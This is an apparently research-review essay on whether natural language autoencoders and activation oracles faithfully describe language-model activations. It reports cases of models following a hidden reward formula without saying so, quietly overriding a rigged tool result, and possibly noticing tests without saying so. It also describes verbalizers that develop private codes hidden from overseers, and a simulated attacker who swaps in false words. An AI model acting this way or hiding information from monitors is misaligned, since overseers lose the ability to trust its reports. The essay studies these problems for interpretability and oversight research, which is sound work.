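More training on differences helped Qwen much more than Gemma 3 12B. The researchers rewarded the verbalizer for naming six of the secret words and for completing analogies, then tested it on seven new words. How often it named the right word rose from 9.2% to 35.8% for Qwen, but only from 5.9% to 10.0% for Gemma. The improved Qwen verbalizer still rarely found "flag" or "flame", and it began to mention "snow" for several copies with other secrets.

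Broader changes were harder to describe. Blasi Núñez and colleagues also used three Qwen models that other researchers had fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports. This kind of fine-tuning makes models misbehave more widely. An AI agent read the descriptions and tried to say what the fine-tuning had been for. On a scale from 1 to 5, its answers averaged 2.67 with an NLA, 3.18 with an activation oracle and 3.55 with the Activation Difference Lens, a method that needs no training. An agent that could only question the models averaged 1.80.

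The NLA's descriptions tended to open with a genre, such as "Blog-style article tone with actionable financial advice structure". The agent mistook these recurring labels for the main finding and often missed the subject matter. A single hidden word is therefore an easier case than a distinction like the one between late and prompt refunds, which is a relation between two dates that no one word in a description would reveal.

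### Why a network may not use what a verbalizer can read

A description can depend on the subject and still be about something that has no effect on what the subject does. In the table of six messages, suppose the next layer adds the two neurons and treats any sum above 3 as a complaint. Complaint A is at (3, 1). Adding (1, −1) moves it to (4, 0), which changes the gap between the neurons from 2 to 4 but leaves the sum at 4, so the network still treats it as a complaint. Adding (−1, −1) moves it to (2, 0), which keeps the gap at 2 but lowers the sum to 2, so the network now treats it as a thank-you note. The activation shows which neuron is higher, but the next layer doesn't use that information. In the NLA example, the description of which neuron is higher had the higher reconstruction score.

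A network's activations can contain information that the network no longer uses. The residual stream carries information forward unless a later layer removes it, so traces of the input words, and of results the network needed for something else, can remain in later layers. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* found that a count could be read from a vision network's last layers even though it made no difference to the network's answer. Huang, Geiger and colleagues likewise found that GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL poorly predicted which neurons would change that model's answers.

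As with a probe, a researcher can test for this by changing the part of the activation that the description mentions and checking whether the behaviour changes to match.

### Steering with an edited description

An NLA makes this kind of test easy to set up, because its reconstructor turns text into activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take a description *z* and edit a few words to get *z*′. They run both through the reconstructor and subtract:

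Δ = AR(*z*′) − AR(*z*).

They then add this difference to the subject's real activation, with a strength α that they choose:

**h** → **h** + α‖**h**‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖.

Steering means adding a vector to change a model's behaviour. Using the difference as that vector leaves the rest of the real activation in place, including whatever the description missed.

The researchers tried this on Claude Opus 4.6 as it completed a rhyming couplet whose first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, before the model had written the second, the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, and used the edited version to steer the model at that position. When the steering was strong enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house", as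 in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

Steering worked only about half the time, and some of the completions were odd ("that of a mouse in a house of a cat"). The plan may matter more at another layer, or the model may spread it over several positions. Replacing the activation outright with the one rebuilt from the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6. In Claude Haiku 3.5, the same replacement reliably produced "mouse", using an NLA trained on the layer where earlier work had located the plan. An edit can therefore fail because the researcher chose the wrong layer, even if the description was right.

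The successful edits also have a simpler explanation, which doesn't require the model to have had a plan. The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the vector may just make "mouse" more likely, as mentioning mice in a prompt would.

A second experiment largely avoids this. The user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Without the formula, Opus 4.6 always gave an odd number. With it, the model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, though the NLA's descriptions did. The researchers edited the descriptions so that even numbers were penalised instead of rewarded, and steered the model at the last character of the formula. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. A random vector had less effect, and every answer was still a number.

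This is stronger evidence because the edit didn't contain the answer. Making the word "penalty" more likely would not produce an odd number. The model had to treat even numbers as the worse choice and pick an odd one, so the edit seems to have changed something its decision depended on.

One remaining explanation is that the vector weakened the formula's influence without reversing it, so the model went back to doing what the user asked. The random vector rules out general disruption but not this. A useful comparison would be a formula that penalises even numbers, with a user who asks for an odd one. If changing "penalty" to "reward" there made the model answer with even numbers against the user's request, weaker influence from the formula could not explain it.

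The result is also fragile. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the model's choice between odd and even depends on small details of the prompt and on the size of the reward, and that they could not reproduce the basic behaviour through Anthropic's public interface. The experiment shows that an edited description can change a decision in the expected way in one artificial setting.

### A wrong answer from a tool

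Researchers can sometimes check a description's causal claim without editing the description. In one test, Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then used its own result.

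A strong explainer could have produced that account from the text alone, by solving the problem and detecting that the reply didn't match the tool's result. So Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked it with an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how much each SAE feature contributed to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model processed the problem, before the tool returned anything. A feature for numbers ending in 92 was active on the tool's result. Both contributed to the final answer, but the earlier one had more influence.

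The graph supports the claim that the model had its own answer and relied on it. It doesn't support the descriptions' references to deception at the point where the model gave its answer. Because no such references appeared earlier, the researchers interpret them as a sign that the model registered the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive anyone. The graph provides no evidence for or against that interpretation. Interpreting the graph also depends on the names of the SAE features, which are themselves descriptions, though "ends in 91" is easier to check than most.

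### What steering leaves untested

Even when steering works, it tests only the words that the researcher changed. The description of the rabbit couplet also mentioned a heading, "Foolish poetry!", and someone asking for help fixing a poem, neither of which was in the prompt. Both details stayed in the edited version, so most of what they contributed to the two reconstructions would have cancelled in the subtraction, and the edit could work equally well without them.

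A successful edit also doesn't prove that the original description was right. Adding "mouse" might change the ending of almost any verse, including one where the model never planned to write "rabbit" and the verbalizer made that up. Researchers could check this by applying the same vector to verses whose descriptions don't mention a rabbit. In this case, earlier work supports the description, because it found by other methods that Haiku 3.5 plans the same rhyme.

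Steering may also fail to distinguish two similar descriptions. Suppose a verbalizer describes an activation in the shop's network as "a refund request made more than 30 days after purchase". A researcher changes "more than" to "less than", steers with the difference, and the network approves the refund. Changing "a request the shop will turn down for lateness" to "a request the shop will accept" might produce a similar vector and the same approval. Both original descriptions would then pass the test, although only the first fits a request made 45 days after a December purchase, which the shop would still accept.

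## Why rebuilding an activation from text does not show that the text is true

Steering takes a separate experiment for each claim. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) seem to offer an easier check, because they produce a reconstruction score for every description. The reconstructor receives only the text, so a high score shows that the text carries information about the activation.

A text can carry the information needed to rebuild an activation without being true. For the six messages to the shop, the labels "complaint" and "thank-you note" gave a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.27. If the verbalizer swapped the two labels every time, the reconstructor would learn the swap, and the FVE would still be 0.27.

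Text can allow a fairly good reconstruction without describing the activation. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on only the last 12 tokens of the input. It reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for an NLA that read the activations at 12 positions. A verbalizer that copied those tokens would therefore score fairly well, but a reader would learn nothing about what the network had done with them.

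### A false sentence near the right point

Suppose an activation in the shop's network has two numbers. The first is large for refund requests. The second is 1 if the purchase was long ago and 0 if it was recent, and the network uses it to turn down late requests. A request made ten weeks after purchase has the activation (10, 1). A reconstructor might rebuild it from four different descriptions like this:

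| Description | Rebuilt activation | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| A customer wants a refund for a kettle bought ten weeks ago | (9, 1) | 1 |
| A customer wants a refund for a kettle | (9, 0.9) | 1.01 |
| A customer wants a refund for a kettle bought ten days ago | (9, 0.8) | 1.04 |
| A customer says thank you for a quick delivery | (1, 0) | 82 |

The third description is false about the one fact that decides the customer's refund, but its error is only 0.04 higher than the true description's. The activation rebuilt from it is also far closer to the right message's activation than to a thank-you note's, so the description would pass a test that involved matching it to one of the two messages.

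These numbers are invented, but there is reason to expect similar ones, because the first and third descriptions differ by one word and a reconstructor that responds smoothly to text will rebuild them as nearby points. Separating them would also reduce its error only a little. Even if it placed "ten days" at exactly (9, 0), the false description's error would be only 2.

### How often the descriptions are false

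Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how often descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations made false claims, counting only claims they could check against the input text. Claude Haiku 4.5 split the descriptions into separate claims and judged each one, with occasional mistakes. False claims were common, and their rate stayed roughly flat throughout training.

Claims about the theme of a text were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and most false claims were related to the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA description included a specific source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage did not mention. Claims were also more likely to be true when they recurred in the descriptions of several of the last ten tokens. The researchers therefore look for recurring themes in NLA descriptions and rely little on single details.

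They also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, deleting true claims worsened it more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones. But the results for individual texts were too noisy to show which claims were true. False claims also did not become rarer during training, which suggests that the difference was too small to matter there.

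For *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained NLAs on three open models with Anthropic's method and had a DeepSeek model check each claim in the descriptions against the source text. The share of claims that the text contradicted or didn't support rose as reconstruction improved. In the NLAs that Anthropic has released for four open models, that share was between 76% and 93%. One source text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description called him Kristopher Ellis and then Tracy Ellzell.

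The two studies used different subject models, texts and judges, any of which could explain why one found a flat rate and the other a rising one. The 76–93% figure also overstates how much is false, because a correct report of something the network inferred but its input never stated would count as unsupported.

The descriptions a natural language autoencoder (NLA) is first trained on can make its later claims much less plausible while barely lowering its reconstruction score. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) describes an experiment in which Michael Zhang and Alex Turner first trained one NLA on implausible descriptions. It finished with a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a normal NLA, but a judge model found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% of the normal NLA's. Before the main stage of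 training, the normal NLA's figure had been 21%.

### Looking for meaning hidden in the wording

Even with the penalty that keeps descriptions readable, the verbalizer could still hide a private code in its choice or order of words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by rewriting descriptions before giving them to the reconstructor. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Removing contradictory claims or cutting the text to two or three sentences lowered the FVE much more, but those changes also remove information.

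Denamganaï got a similar result with an NLA for Qwen2.5 7B. When another model reworded a description without changing its meaning, the rebuilt activation typically moved only 2.1% as far as it did when the description was replaced with one from a different conversation. Shuffling the words moved it 15.2% as far. About one rewording in twenty moved it more than 25% as far, and nothing in the text showed which ones would.

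However, a verbalizer and reconstructor trained together can develop a private code. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) trained small NLAs on stories and marketplace scenes built from templates, so he knew every fact in each text. In all five standard runs, the reconstructor came to rely on some false words. When he replaced it with one that had never trained with that verbalizer, the share of those words that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their effect.

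Paraphrasing the text can reveal a code that depends on exact words, but not one that depends on their meaning. If a verbalizer always called complaints "thank-you notes", the model that rebuilds activations from its text would probably rebuild a complaint's activation just as well from "message of gratitude" or from a French translation.

### Picking out an activation without describing it

Denamganaï distinguishes identification, which is telling which activation a description belongs to, from discrimination, which is telling a true description of an activation from a false description of the same one. A reconstruction score can fail to separate these two abilities. An overseer needs discrimination, but NLA training never compares the truth of two descriptions of the same activation.

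To measure both, he used the NLA's own reconstructor as a substitute for a human overseer. It rebuilds an activation from a candidate description *c*, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the result and the real activation **h**:

score(*c*) = cos(AR(*c*), **h**).

This substitute trained with the verbalizer, and its score uses the real activation. A person would have neither advantage but could check the conversation itself. The experiment is therefore most informative about the reconstruction score.

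For 40 conversations, Denamganaï had another model change one claim in each description. In one case, the only change was from "trademark" to "copyright". He kept only the changes that a judge model confirmed had altered the meaning.

| Test | Result | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Original description picks out its activation among 40 | 0.950 | 0.025 |
| Description with one claim falsified picks out the same activation | 0.949 | 0.025 |
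| Original scores higher than descriptions of other conversations | 320 of 320 comparisons | 50% |
| Original scores higher than a version with one claim falsified | 60.2% of comparisons | 50% |

The last result has a 95% interval of 47.1% to 72.8%, so it could be due to chance. Replacing one word without checking that the claim became false gave results between 48% and 51%. The difference may reflect a weak signal for truth, but the intervals overlap.

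Discrimination is so poor because falsifying a claim barely changes the reconstruction error. On average, the rebuilt activation is already about 22 degrees away from the real one. Falsifying one claim adds 0.06 degrees to that error, while a light paraphrase that keeps every claim true adds 1.78, about 30 times as much. Substituting the description of another activation adds 23.86. The increase from a falsehood is so small partly because changing a single token moves the rebuilt activation by about 1.6 degrees, nearly at right angles to the existing error. A right-angled triangle with sides of 22 and 1.6 has a long side of √(22² + 1.6²) ≈ 22.06, an increase of 0.06 degrees over the original error.

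Denamganaï may underestimate the reconstructor by treating the verbalizer's original description as true. Lek and colleagues found that most claims by a released NLA for the same model were contradicted or unsupported. If an original claim was already false, the test compares two false claims and has no right answer. If half of the claims were true before they were altered, and the reconstructor guessed at random on the rest, it would have to be right about 70% of the time on the true ones to reach 60.2% overall. Denamganaï also tested only one NLA, and only on claims about the conversation.

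Dingeto reached a similar conclusion with a different test on an NLA for the same Qwen model. He changed 1,517 specific claims, one at a time, to false alternatives and measured how much the reconstruction score fell. With a moderate threshold for what counts as a fall, the score fell for only 2.1% of the claims. This is a lower bound, because a related check detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If the main test misses claims at the same rate, the real share is about 7.5%. Paraphrasing whole descriptions did little damage, but hiding their content words ruined the reconstruction, so the score seems to depend on the gist.

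Many of the details in the text may not have been in the activation. Probes recovered specific facts from the activation about a third as well as they recovered the gist. A verbalizer that has learned to write several paragraphs will fill them with plausible details, and the reconstruction score barely penalizes them.

### Sufficient but not faithful

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes the same distinction for claims about what an activation does. A description is sufficient if someone can recover the activation from it, which is all that reconstruction tests. A description is faithful if it correctly states the role the activation plays in producing the output.

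Their example is a description with two parts: a list of apologetic words that trigger the activation, such as "sorry", and a claim that the activation is a decision to break bad news gently. The list may be enough to locate the activation. If so, removing the claim, or replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would barely change the score. Similarly, in the shop's network, "a refund request made ten weeks after purchase" identifies an activation, and "which the network will turn down for lateness" describes what it does.

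Šekrst and Geld contrast this with an earlier experiment on Claude Haiku 3.5. The model had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and researchers found an internal feature for Texas. When they replaced it with one for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. A wrong account of what the feature did would probably not have predicted this change.

Words about an activation's role do affect reconstruction. For example, changing "reward" to "penalty" in an NLA's description produced a vector that changed Claude's choice between odd and even numbers. Šekrst and Geld accept this, but argue that the score depends only on where a word moves the rebuilt activation. A false word that moved it to the same place as a true one would therefore get the same score.

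They interpret the deletion experiment in the same way. False claims related to the text help more than unrelated ones, as expected if the score measures closeness. But the claims that Anthropic's researchers deleted and those that Denamganaï and Dingeto altered were all about the input text. None of these studies tested claims about what the model was doing, so the evidence that reconstruction fails for those claims is indirect.

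This matters most when there is no other way to check the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use NLAs to look for signs that Claude suspects it is being tested but does not say so. The signs were more common in test transcripts than in ordinary use, and less common when the researchers made the tests more realistic. According to Šekrst and Geld, this shows that something in the model tracks the difference between tests and ordinary use. They add that an activation that represents artificial-looking prompts would behave the same way, so the result does not show that Claude believes it is being tested.

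One proposal is to report the two parts of a description separately and mark any claim about an activation's role as a hypothesis until someone has tested it by intervention. A researcher could start by editing the claim and reconstructing the activation from the edited text. If the reconstruction doesn't change, the reconstruction score never supported the claim. If it does change, the researcher can use the difference between the two reconstructions for steering. The proposal also includes publishing the error rate for checkable claims as a minimum estimate of the error rate for the rest, although nothing guarantees that the two rates are related.

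### Rewarding more than one best guess

One repair changes what the reconstructor has to do. Lek and colleagues point out that a single best guess can waste true information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1), and a description correctly says that it is horizontal. This rules out half the possibilities, but the remaining two still average to (0, 0), as all four did. If every guess must have length 1, as in NLA training, the smallest average squared error is

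2 − 2‖**μ**‖,

where **μ** is the average of the activations that fit the description. Here **μ** is zero with or without the description, so the error is 2 either way and the verbalizer earns nothing for being right.

Their method, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation,

**x** = *a***h** + *b***ε**, with *a*² + *b*² = 1,

where **ε** is random noise. The reconstructor has to recover the original from the copy and the description together. If the noisy copy lies halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1), the word "horizontal" settles which one it came from. The verbalizer's reward adds up the reconstructor's errors across many noise levels, so it depends on the whole range of activations that fit a description. In this example, an ideal reconstructor would reward "horizontal" with about log 2, or one bit.

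The table compares Flow-NLA with NLAs that Lek and colleagues trained in the standard way. The accuracy columns show how often a judge model correctly answered questions about the source texts using only the descriptions.

| Subject | Claims contradicted or unsupported, standard | Same, Flow-NLA | Accuracy on text questions, standard | Same, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
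| Gemma 3 12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

The descriptions stayed about as useful for these questions and contained fewer unsupported claims, though most claims still lacked support in the text. They were slightly worse for predicting whether Qwen or Apertus would answer a request, refuse it or ask for clarification, and slightly better for Gemma. The theory explains why standard training can ignore true information, but not why Flow-NLA would produce fewer false claims, since its reward doesn't check truth either. Lek and colleagues note technical differences between the runs that make it hard to attribute the results to the new reward alone.

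### Training the subject so that claims can be checked

Dingeto first tried rewarding the verbalizer for claims on which the reconstruction depends. The reward went up because the verbalizer rearranged its sentences, while an independent test of the claims found no improvement. He then changed the subject model instead. His method, RECAP, attaches small linear classifiers to one of the subject's layers and trains them together with the subject to predict chosen facts about the text. The training loss is

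*L* = *L*_language + *w* · *L*_facts,

where *w* sets how much the facts count. This pushes the subject to keep those facts in a form that a linear probe can read, so an auditor can check a verbalizer's claims against a new probe that had no part in the training.

On the template texts, new verbalizers then got the chosen facts right almost every time, and the private codes disappeared. On Pythia-160M, a real but very small language model, Dingeto chose 64 words and trained the subject to keep track of which had appeared recently. This training did not measurably worsen its language modelling. When a new verbalizer named words from the text, it was right 44% of the time, compared with 6% for a model without this training. The probe did better than the verbalizer, ranking true claims above false ones with an AUC of 0.965, compared with 0.823 for the ordinary model.

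Dingeto also simulated an attacker who replaces a true word in a description with whichever false one lowers the reconstruction score least. This removed about 87% of the penalty for using a false word. The probe still detected the false words with an AUC of 0.952, but the same kind of probe scored only 0.508 on the ordinary model, which is about chance.

The protection covers only the chosen words. On other words, the trained model did no better than the ordinary one (0.66 against 0.70). Someone could use RECAP to keep lateness readable in the shop's network, but only if they already knew that lateness mattered, so RECAP can't check a distinction that nobody has stated. RECAP also shows only that the information is present. In Dingeto's tests, changing the activation barely affected Pythia's behaviour.

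### Agreement and confidence

An auditor could accept that some answers are wrong and try to work out which ones to trust. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compares five ways to do this, using oracles of 8 to 27 billion parameters. When asked to name the secret word that a fine-tuned model was hiding, the oracles were right between 17% and 65% of the time. A confidence score is calibrated if answers given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

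Asking the oracle to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 did not work. For one model hiding the word "blue", the oracle reported 100% confidence in both a right answer and a wrong one. Asking the same question twenty times with some randomness was more useful, because agreement among the samples was 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one. This agreement score was the best calibrated of the methods that let the oracle answer freely. Five known secret words were enough to tune the amount of randomness. With more labelled examples, a rescaled probability of the answer did about as well from a single attempt.

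If the auditor can list the possible answers in advance, having the oracle score each one works better than having it answer in free text. With 20 candidate words, scoring raised every oracle's accuracy and in some cases more than doubled it, partly because generic words such as "secret" compete with the right answer in free text.

These results come from oracles and single words, and paragraphs of claims may be harder to calibrate. Agreement also can't correct a mistake the explainer makes every time. If all twenty descriptions of the late-refund feature read "refund requests", they agree but still leave out the delay. The auditor would discover the omission only by including "late refund requests" among the candidates, or by having labelled examples with the same kind of error.

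### When more training hurts

In November 2026, Bazzani and Mossing published tests that come closer to an auditor's work than reconstruction does. They trained 12 NLAs on Qwen3 8B, with three runs for each of four versions of the method, and tested them throughout training. Some tests covered information that Qwen seemed to register but could not report well, such as the period in which a book was written or the native language of an essay's author. Qwen usually guessed these better from the NLA's descriptions than from the text itself. Claude Opus 4.8, a far more capable model, was much more accurate than Qwen when given only the text. If Opus were the explainer, a right answer would therefore be weaker evidence that the information came from Qwen's activations.

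Every test score rose during the first 100 of 500 training steps. After that, the NLAs kept getting better at finding secret words and at naming concepts that the researchers had injected into the activations. But they got worse at identifying a book's period and at naming a plausible method behind Qwen's answers to maths problems, even though reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that details that help reconstruction more may replace useful information in the description.

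Scores for guessing a blogger's age, or whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, hardly changed after the first 100 training steps. The activations may contain little information about either. If so, training the explainer further would not help.

Another experiment rewarded the verbalizer directly for true descriptions. Opus 4.8 compared each description with the source text and several likely continuations, then scored its accuracy from 1 to 9. When this reward applied throughout training, the verbalizer avoided mistakes by becoming vague. For a notice about a Korean language event at Cornell, the standard NLA wrongly mentioned Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, while the NLA trained with the reward described an academic event, probably at a university. Adding the reward only for a final 50 steps worked better. The share of correct claims rose substantially, and the only clear loss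 was in detecting injected concepts.

The judge could check claims only against text and gave no credit for claims about the model's internal state, so this reward did not favor accurate claims about that state over inaccurate ones.

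## What a genuine articulation requires, and an experiment to test for it

Researchers use at least three standards for what makes a description good, and a description can meet one while failing another. One standard is whether a judge finds that the description fits the text, and another is how well the description allows reconstruction.

### Predicting, explaining and preserving

Mayne and colleagues judge an explanation by how much it helps an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions. Šekrst and Geld judge it by whether it correctly describes the role an internal state plays in producing the output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train their verbalizers to preserve the information in an activation, though they don't offer this as a definition of a good explanation.

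Suppose the shop's network decides on refunds by looking only at the order number, and refuses any order below 5,000. In the messages the shop has collected, those happen to be the orders more than 30 days old. A customer writes, "Order 1042, bought ten weeks ago, refund please." Here are four possible descriptions of the network's activation:

| Description | Helps predict similar messages | Gives the right cause | Lets someone rebuild the activation |
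|---|---|---|---|
| "It will refuse, because the purchase was over 30 days ago" | Yes | No | Poorly |
| "Its decision depends on the order number" | Hardly | Yes | Poorly |
| The customer's message, word for word | No | No | Yes |
| "It will refuse, because the order number is below 5,000" | Yes | Yes | Poorly |

The copied message allows a perfect reconstruction, because anyone with the network can run the message through it again. But it doesn't help with prediction, because the observer in Mayne and colleagues' test already has the message. The last description is the best of the four, but it omits the product, the wording and everything else that shapes the activation. Preserving information is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for stating a distinction.

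The first description would be correct if the aim were to recover the rule behind the training data. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes that aim from describing what the model uses, and treats only what the model uses as the ground truth for an explanation, even when the model relies on a spurious correlation.

A description that correctly predicts the network's outputs is more likely to identify their cause when the test inputs are more unusual. If a researcher changes "ten weeks" to "two days" and leaves the order number alone, the first description predicts an approval, but the network still refuses. Mayne and colleagues take their test cases from real data, however, because invented changes can produce incoherent cases, such as medically impossible patients. The date and the order number rarely vary independently in real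 messages, so a test that uses only real messages may not reveal that a description gives the wrong cause.

A description can predict a network's output on every input without identifying the mechanism that produces it. The network that learned to add modulo 113 gave the same answers on its training examples when it had memorised them as it did later, when it used angles. An articulation, as defined at the start, only has to divide inputs as the network does, so it has to meet the prediction standard for the network's internal division. A description offered as an explanation of behaviour also has to give the right cause.

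### Skills and the statements that describe them

Ryle (1945), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, argues that knowing how to do something can't be reduced to knowing truths. He imagines a clever chess player who teaches a weak opponent every rule and maxim he can think of. The opponent memorises them all but still plays badly, because he doesn't notice when a maxim applies. Another maxim about when to apply the first ones wouldn't help, since he would have to apply that one too. Similarly, if every intelligent act first required someone to consider a rule intelligently, no such act could begin, because considering that rule would first require considering another.

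If Ryle is right, there is no reason to expect a network that separates late requests from prompt ones to contain anything like a sentence about lateness. He still held that it is always possible in principle to state why a skilled person tends to succeed, much as logicians wrote down patterns of inference that people already used. A correct description may fail because its reader can't apply it, so a test has to specify the reader.

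Others have disputed Ryle's distinction. Snowdon's *Knowing How and Knowing That* questions whether there are two kinds of knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Gilbert Ryle*, the philosopher Jerry Fodor admitted that he would be "in trouble" if it were a mistake to answer such questions with mechanisms, and argued at length that it isn't. The point about readers holds either way, because even if chess skill consists entirely of knowing truths, the weak player evidently lacks some that his teacher could not put into words.

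Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, puts more weight on what people can't say. We can pick out a friend at a glance, but our description of the friend will usually fit millions of other people. British police at the time built likenesses from a file of 550 facial features, and the result was still only one clue among others. Polanyi also cites experiments in which people learned to expect an electric shock after certain nonsense syllables, but named the wrong syllables when asked which ones preceded it.

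The example of the face suggests that a description has to separate a feature from its closest neighbours, because a true description can fit many features. Polanyi's account of teaching suggests also checking whether the scorer supplies information missing from the description. A pupil who succeeds by following instructions has to discover, by his own effort, something the teacher was unable to tell him. A strong scorer can also fill such gaps. Given "refund requests that break the shop's rules", it may use its knowledge of shops to infer that the rule is about lateness, and the description will get credit for information it doesn't contain.

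Polanyi accepts that studies of movement can reveal part of what a cyclist does, but thinks they are always incomplete. Researchers studying a neural network, by contrast, can record every step of its computation. If a distinction still can't be put into words, the obstacle is more likely to be the length of the description or a lack of suitable concepts than incomplete observation.

### Confident reports and finite evidence

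In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often have no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. As Šekrst and Geld recount, Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people instead base their explanations on the context and on general beliefs about how decisions are made. In a later experiment, Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then sometimes secretly swapped the photographs. Many people didn't notice, and gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected. A follow-up analysis found few systematic differences in language between these explanations and those for real choices.

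Mayne and colleagues report a similar case with OpenAI's GPT-5.2. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. The model chose to continue straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied in 1978 that Nisbett and Wilson had compared individual reports with effects measured across groups, a comparison that can't show what any one person had access to. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon distinguished reports of information a person was already attending to, which can be reliable, from explanations that require further inference. A verbalizer's descriptions seem closer to those explanations, because it interprets an activation after the subject has produced it.

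A description's fluency and confidence should therefore not count as evidence of its accuracy without an independent record of what the network did. Johansson's team could identify the false reports only because they had recorded the original choices. Such a record matters more with a larger explainer, because it has learned better generalizations about how decisions are made and its mistakes will be more plausible.

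Any such record is finite, and a finite set of cases fits many rules. Saul Kripke made this problem famous in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose someone has only added numbers below 57. Their answers fit addition, but they also fit "quaddition", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. Their past answers don't settle whether they should answer 125 or 5 for 68 + 57. Šekrst and Geld describe a similar problem for an internal state that is active whenever a prompt mentions Dallas, Houston or El Paso. It might stand for Texas, for those three cities, or for large cities in the southern United States.

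One reply is that the rule depends on what the person *would* answer in new cases. This works better for a network than for a person, since a researcher can run the network on prompts about Amarillo and Atlanta. Kripke objected that people are also disposed to make mistakes. If the late-refund feature also fires on any refund request that mentions a birthday, its behaviour doesn't settle whether the network follows "late refund requests" imperfectly or a stranger rule perfectly. An articulation has to include the birthdays, because its purpose is to describe the distinction the network makes, whatever its designers intended.

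Kripke's solution, which he finds in Wittgenstein, is that we say someone means addition when their answers agree with those of our community. Likewise, a description has a testable meaning only if readers agree about which inputs fit it.

### Two reporters with the same training score

Choosing better test cases is harder when nobody knows the right answers. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show, and another, the reporter, uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People train the reporter on situations simple enough that they can be sure of the answer.

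This training could produce a direct translator, which converts the predictor's internal account of events into human terms, or a human simulator, which gives the answer a person watching the footage would give. The two give the same answers on the training data, and so have the same loss, if the people labelling it make no mistakes. Any labelling mistake gives the simulator a lower loss, because it makes the same mistake. The two give different answers when a thief puts a false picture in front of the camera. The predictor may represent the trick, since it has to forecast the false picture, but the simulator will report that the diamond is safe.

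An explainer that recovers a message from a network's activation and then states what any careful reader would conclude from that message is a kind of human simulator. More general ability makes an explainer better at this. A larger explainer could therefore score high without describing what the network computes, so the test needs to include cases where the network's result would differ from a careful reader's conclusion.

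The Alignment Research Center, which published their report, offered prizes for solutions and received 197 proposals. Its post *ELK prize results* discusses the main ideas. One considers two worlds that produce identical footage, although the diamond is missing from one of them. A simulator has to give the same answers in both, so training could reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's state. But a reporter could earn that reward by using the state as a source of random numbers. Another idea is to reward the reporter when its answers help a second model guess the predictor's activations, which is close to the training objective of a natural language autoencoder. The organisation objected that the reporter could hide information in its phrasing, or in arbitrary answers to questions that people can't settle.

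These worst-case arguments show that training could produce a simulator, but not how often it does. Some experiments are more encouraging. *Split Personality Training* (2026) reports that Mallen and Belrose, in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models*, used linear probes to recover correct answers from models' activations even when the models' outputs were wrong. Their method requires someone to know which question to ask. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a model under evaluators of varying quality, tells it which evaluator is being used, and then asks it to answer as if for an ideal one. This could favour honest reports, but it relies on the model generalising to an evaluator that was not used in training.

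The idea of two worlds with the same footage is still useful for testing, even if it fails as a training reward. Torrielli and colleagues have already run a test of this kind, in which they gave the same prompts to copies with different secret words and compared them.

### Five criteria

These arguments and the earlier tests suggest five criteria:

| Criterion | When it is necessary | How a merely plausible description can meet it |
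|---|---|---|
| It is correct on near-miss pairs | Always | By guessing, or by being wrong only about differences that the pairs don't test |
| It separates the feature from its neighbours | Always, unless a neighbour divides inputs in the same way | By naming a detail that happens to be absent from the neighbours chosen |
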